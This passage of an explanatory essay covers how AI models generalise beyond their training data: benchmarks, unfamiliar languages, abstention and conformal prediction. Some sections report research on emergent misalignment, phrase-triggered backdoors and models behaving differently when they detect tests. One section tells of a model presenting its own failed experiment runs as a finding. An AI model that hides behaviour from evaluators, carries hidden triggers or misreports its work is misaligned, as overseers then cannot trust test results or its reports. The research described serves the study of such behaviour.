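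Sharma and Chopra gave models the same 80 short tasks, such as sorting numbers, in Python and in five languages that people invented mostly for fun. One of the five, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and the code-sharing site GitHub lists about 340 Python projects for every Brainfuck one. The best models solved all 80 tasks in Python, but no model solved more than about 11 per cent in any of the other five languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved two of the 80 in Brainfuck. Showing the models three worked examples made almost no difference.

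A few months later, the same model solved 79 of the 80 tasks when it could keep files, run its code without limit and submit up to three answers per task (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). It mostly wrote Python programs that produced Brainfuck code instead of writing Brainfuck directly. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 29. The tools therefore helped both by letting the model practise and by letting it turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

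Other models given the same tools did much worse. The table shows five of the six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test that uses real problems from popular Python projects.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average over four unfamiliar languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
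| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

A company that uses a private programming language would learn little from the first column about which agent to buy. The weaker agents needed more than the idea of generating code. Describing the strategy to Sonnet 4.6 did not raise its score above 12 of 80 Brainfuck tasks, but giving it a small library of Python tools raised the score to 64. The same library raised Haiku 4.5's score only from 4 to 7.

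### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training (*fine-tuning*) on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as a recommendation that AI enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model gave them much less often on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

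The training examples were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "harm the user". To test whether the insecure code alone caused the hostile answers, Betley and colleagues kept the code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. The resulting model gave almost no hostile answers to other questions. OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect in a model that had developed it.

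In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. That model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. Someone who did not know the phrase could have tested the model on thousands of ordinary questions without finding anything wrong.

### Tests as samples of use

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, and people use the scores to judge how well a model will do the work they have in mind. The tasks are rarely a random sample of that work, because test designers prefer tasks that are clear, self-contained and easy to grade. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks based on paid office work and concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole job.

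In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

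*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a test of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A high rank on the index therefore did not mean a model's work was good enough for Epoch.

With as few as 11 tasks, luck can make one model look better than another. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from one task to another, the average gap over 11 tasks has a typical error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Epoch's tasks are also a selected sample of its work. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. The remaining tasks therefore understate how much of Epoch's work AI can handle, though it makes sense to stop testing what a model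 can already do.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. ShellBench is a benchmark of everyday office and personal tasks based on more than 10 million real interactions with AI agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 in one software environment and worse in another. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 per cent in the first and 38 per cent in the second. A score therefore measures a model together with its software, and users may have different software.

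Records of actual use avoid some of these problems, but people still choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. The company warned that some of the rise may be due to changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the overall success rate would rise from 30 to 47 per cent even if the agents did not improve.

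Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such records from companies' own work with forecasts based on benchmarks. Both measure a task's length by the time it would take a person, and give the length at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In the companies' records, this was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments by Naam, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this difference arises because the benchmark times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long. Naam thinks benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks, although the benchmark estimates are also extrapolated from an index rather than measured directly.

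### Whether models behave differently in tests

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model responds to signs that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that it is in a simulation, where its actions will have no real consequences.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple statistical classifier to the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier scored a random test prompt higher than a random prompt from real use more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In earlier work that *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews, leading models sorted transcripts into tests and real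 use better than chance, but worse than people.

The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers suppressed such reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between settings, and another study that found little effect when models mentioned being tested. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a reassuring result for one model does not necessarily hold for another.

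Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 1 per cent of the cases it treats as tests and 10 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the measured rate of harmful behaviour will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 per cent. The rate in real use will be 10 per cent, assuming the model never mistakes real use for a test. More tests of the same kind would only make the 2.8 per cent estimate more precise.

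If the model mentions only half the tests it recognises, testers who discard every case in which it mentions one will still find a rate of only 4 per cent in the remaining cases. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about a model that mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in real use. The developers call this comparison a useful check, but say that a model's silence is no evidence that it has not recognised a test.

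A better approach is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated ordinary use of GPT-5.2 and compared three measures of test recognition. All three were within 2.6 times their level in real use, much closer than in traditional safety tests. This approach works less well for rare and dangerous situations, because a realistic setting cannot hide how unusual the task is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not yet give to models.

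### Open problems and what counts as outside

Despite these failures, models can do more than repeat what was in their training data. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*. An OpenAI model has also helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. No training data could have contained these proofs, because nobody had found them.

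The proofs and the failures on office work are compatible. A new proof can be built from definitions, earlier theorems and methods that are all in the training data, much as the recursive model solved long problems made of familiar parts. Mathematicians can also check a proof by computer. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include a correct proof (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is more than 99.99 per cent), and the checker would find it. No program can check in this way whether a chart suits Epoch's style.

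Successes in mathematics are also a selected sample, since people hear more about the problems that models solved than about those they failed to solve. One proof is enough to refute the claim that models never go beyond their training data, but not to estimate how likely they are to solve the next open problem, let alone succeed at other kinds of work.

For a system trained on much of what people have written, "outside the training data" can mean that the exact answer was missing, that similar cases were rare, or that an important condition never varied. The Riemann hypothesis was outside in the first sense, and Brainfuck in the second. The training data probably included little about what Epoch wants for a particular chart, or how to choose when its wishes conflict, even though Epoch's work looks ordinary and the data must have contained millions of charts and articles. How hard a task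 seems to people is therefore a poor guide to how far it is from a model's training data.

Two recent results leave it unclear how well models perform outside their training conditions. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, though its training may have included related material. It scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that a model has to explore, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3 per cent with the standard software, according to figures thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Whether it can handle unfamiliar environments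 therefore depends partly on which set-up one counts.

### Broader training data

The most direct remedy is to train on cases that separate the two rules. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, their agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over just the last fifth of the level. More variation was needed in a maze, however. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

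To prepare a model for new conditions, the training data must vary in the right respect. The CoinRun levels differed in their layout, obstacles and enemies, which taught the agent to get through new levels but not to look for the coin. Voigt and colleagues found that training on formulas that varied in both structure and behaviour raised the success rate on unfamiliar formulas to about 19 per cent, from about 10 per cent when only one of the two varied.

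### Detecting unfamiliar cases and declining to answer

A model might be able to detect that a case is unfamiliar even if it cannot handle it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved the agents' results, but methods that relied on an agent's internal state requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. They found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin, which the agent had never needed to track during training, so a coin in the wrong place did not register as unusual.

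Estimating how probable an input is under the training distribution is not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs either. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks to make this estimate using small photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks then gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, a kind of image they had not been trained on, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

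Declining to answer works better when the decision is based on the model's past mistakes. In 2020 Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang took a program trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on a mix of those questions and questions from other sources. When it answered only the questions on which its confidence was highest, it could answer 48 per cent of them with 80 per cent accuracy. They then trained a second program to predict the first one's errors, using examples from another source that was not in the test. When these predictions determined which questions to answer, the first program could answer 56 per cent at the same accuracy.

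Ordinary scoring discourages models from declining, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never is. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models on a set of hard factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The first model is slightly better by the usual measure, but when the second model does answer, it is right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the first.

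### Prediction sets adjusted for shift

A model can also give a range or a set of answers rather than a single answer. *Conformal prediction* is a method for making such a set wide enough to have at least a chosen probability of containing the true answer. Suppose that a program estimates the weight of each fish, and the staff have 99 weighed fish that it did not train on. They rank its 99 errors by size, whether too high or too low, and the 90th smallest is 200 grams. For the next fish, they report the program's estimate plus or minus 200 grams. If all 100 fish are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so the range has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true weight. This holds even if the program is inaccurate, though its ranges will then be wide.

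If the new fish come from another river, they may not be exchangeable with the old ones. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues tested this in 2019 with measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They chose test cases with a different mix of conditions, and ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of the true values contained only about 82 per cent. Weighting the earlier cases by how common their conditions were in the new mix brought the figure back to about 90 per cent. This correction assumes that the relationship between conditions and noise stays the same. If the earlier cases include nothing like the new one, the method can maintain the 90 per cent rate only by giving an unlimited range.

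In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version that needs no assumption about how conditions change. It widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Let α be the share of misses the user will accept and αₜ the share the method aims for at step t. After each result,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small number that sets the speed of adjustment. Because αₜ always stays close to the range from 0 to 1, misses cannot run above or below α for long. With α and the starting value at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions will be within about one percentage point of 10 per cent, whatever happens.

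The method needs to be given the true answer after each prediction, and it controls only the average error rate. Russell's chicken could have used it for 300 mornings with a target error rate of 10 per cent and been right about its food every morning except the last.
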